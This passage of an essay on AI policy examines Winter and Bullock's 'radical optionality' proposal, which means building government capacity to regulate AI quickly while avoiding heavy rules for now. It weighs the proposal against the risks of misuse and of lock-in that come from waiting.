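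The most developed proposal of this kind for AI is "radical optionality". Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, published it as an essay on 20 April 2026. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026) is a short announcement of the essay. In a July article, Bullock (2026) contrasted the idea with "permissionless innovation", which would leave AI mostly to existing laws and voluntary standards, and with strict rules that would hold back frontier models until developers proved them safe.

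*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) assumes that AI might cause a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, a higher bar than Dafoe's definition sets. It also assumes that nobody knows what these AI systems will be able to do, that their military uses will make some government oversight inevitable, and that governments will need years to build the capacity for that oversight. It concludes that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate competently at short notice.

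Much of the preparation is gathering information. Developers would report safety results to a government office and publish what is not sensitive, auditors would check their claims, and the law would protect employees who disclose serious dangers. Winter and Bullock think the burden can be very small. They estimate that an abandoned American proposal would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. They also want governments to test models, hire more experts than they currently need, and help companies protect models from theft. The extra hiring fits Dafoe's view that trained people would remain useful even if early plans failed.

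When rules are necessary, Winter and Bullock favor flexible ones, such as "if-then" rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, like a model passing a test for dangerous abilities. They would also let a regulator define "frontier model", because a regulator can update the definition faster than a legislature can. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model whose base model had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. Legislators would have needed a new bill to lower the threshold.

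The AI Act shows how hard it is to foresee which parts of a law will need to change. The Commission can revise the threshold for advanced models, but legislators wrote the focus on models, rather than on the companies that make them, into the Act itself. Winter and Bullock note that this focus often makes it unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has made a new one that carries its own legal duties.

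Preserving options still requires some foresight. Winter and Bullock argue that the stakes justify almost unlimited spending, even on a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Their argument holds if the only risk is wasted money. If the measure might backfire, higher stakes increase the possible harm as well as the benefit, so they cannot make up for doubt about which is more likely. Winter and Bullock do warn against counterproductive measures, but officials would have to recognise them in advance.

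The main danger is that a government will misuse its new capacity. Winter and Bullock take this seriously, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals. Information about which models can break into computer systems is less obviously open to abuse than the power to seize a model, though an intelligence agency might use the information to plan attacks.

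### How waiting can lock in

A government that postpones a decision may lose some of its options. While it waits, companies build data centres, customers come to rely on AI systems and the industry gains money for lobbying. Some changes, such as the publication of a model's weights, are irreversible.

Waiting also lets others write the first version of the rules, as developers did with their safety frameworks. Those frameworks may well have been better than anything legislators would have written in 2019, but the influence developers gained over their own regulation would be hard to take back.

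Winter and Bullock accept part of this objection. They warn that governments that wait until the risks are unmistakable to start building capacity will probably miss the best time for a proportionate response. They opposed the 2025 proposal to suspend state AI laws for the same reason. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it would probably not have soon reversed the suspension or replaced the state laws with federal ones. The suspension, which its supporters presented as a pause, could have left the country without state or federal AI rules for years.

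Supporters of stricter regulation could extend the argument to Winter and Bullock's own advice to avoid heavy rules for now. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a government that spends that year collecting reports may learn which rule it needed too late to apply it. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are closer to the truth, the government would have more than twenty years to use what it learned, and a strict rule adopted in haste could do harm for much of that time.

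Governments cannot avoid this choice by trying to keep every option open. Liebert and Schmidt observe that taking Collingridge's criteria seriously might prevent people from developing new technologies at all. Some options also conflict. A government that wants to be able to halt AI development in 2028 may have to start tracking advanced chips now, and the tracking system could outlast the emergency it was meant for.
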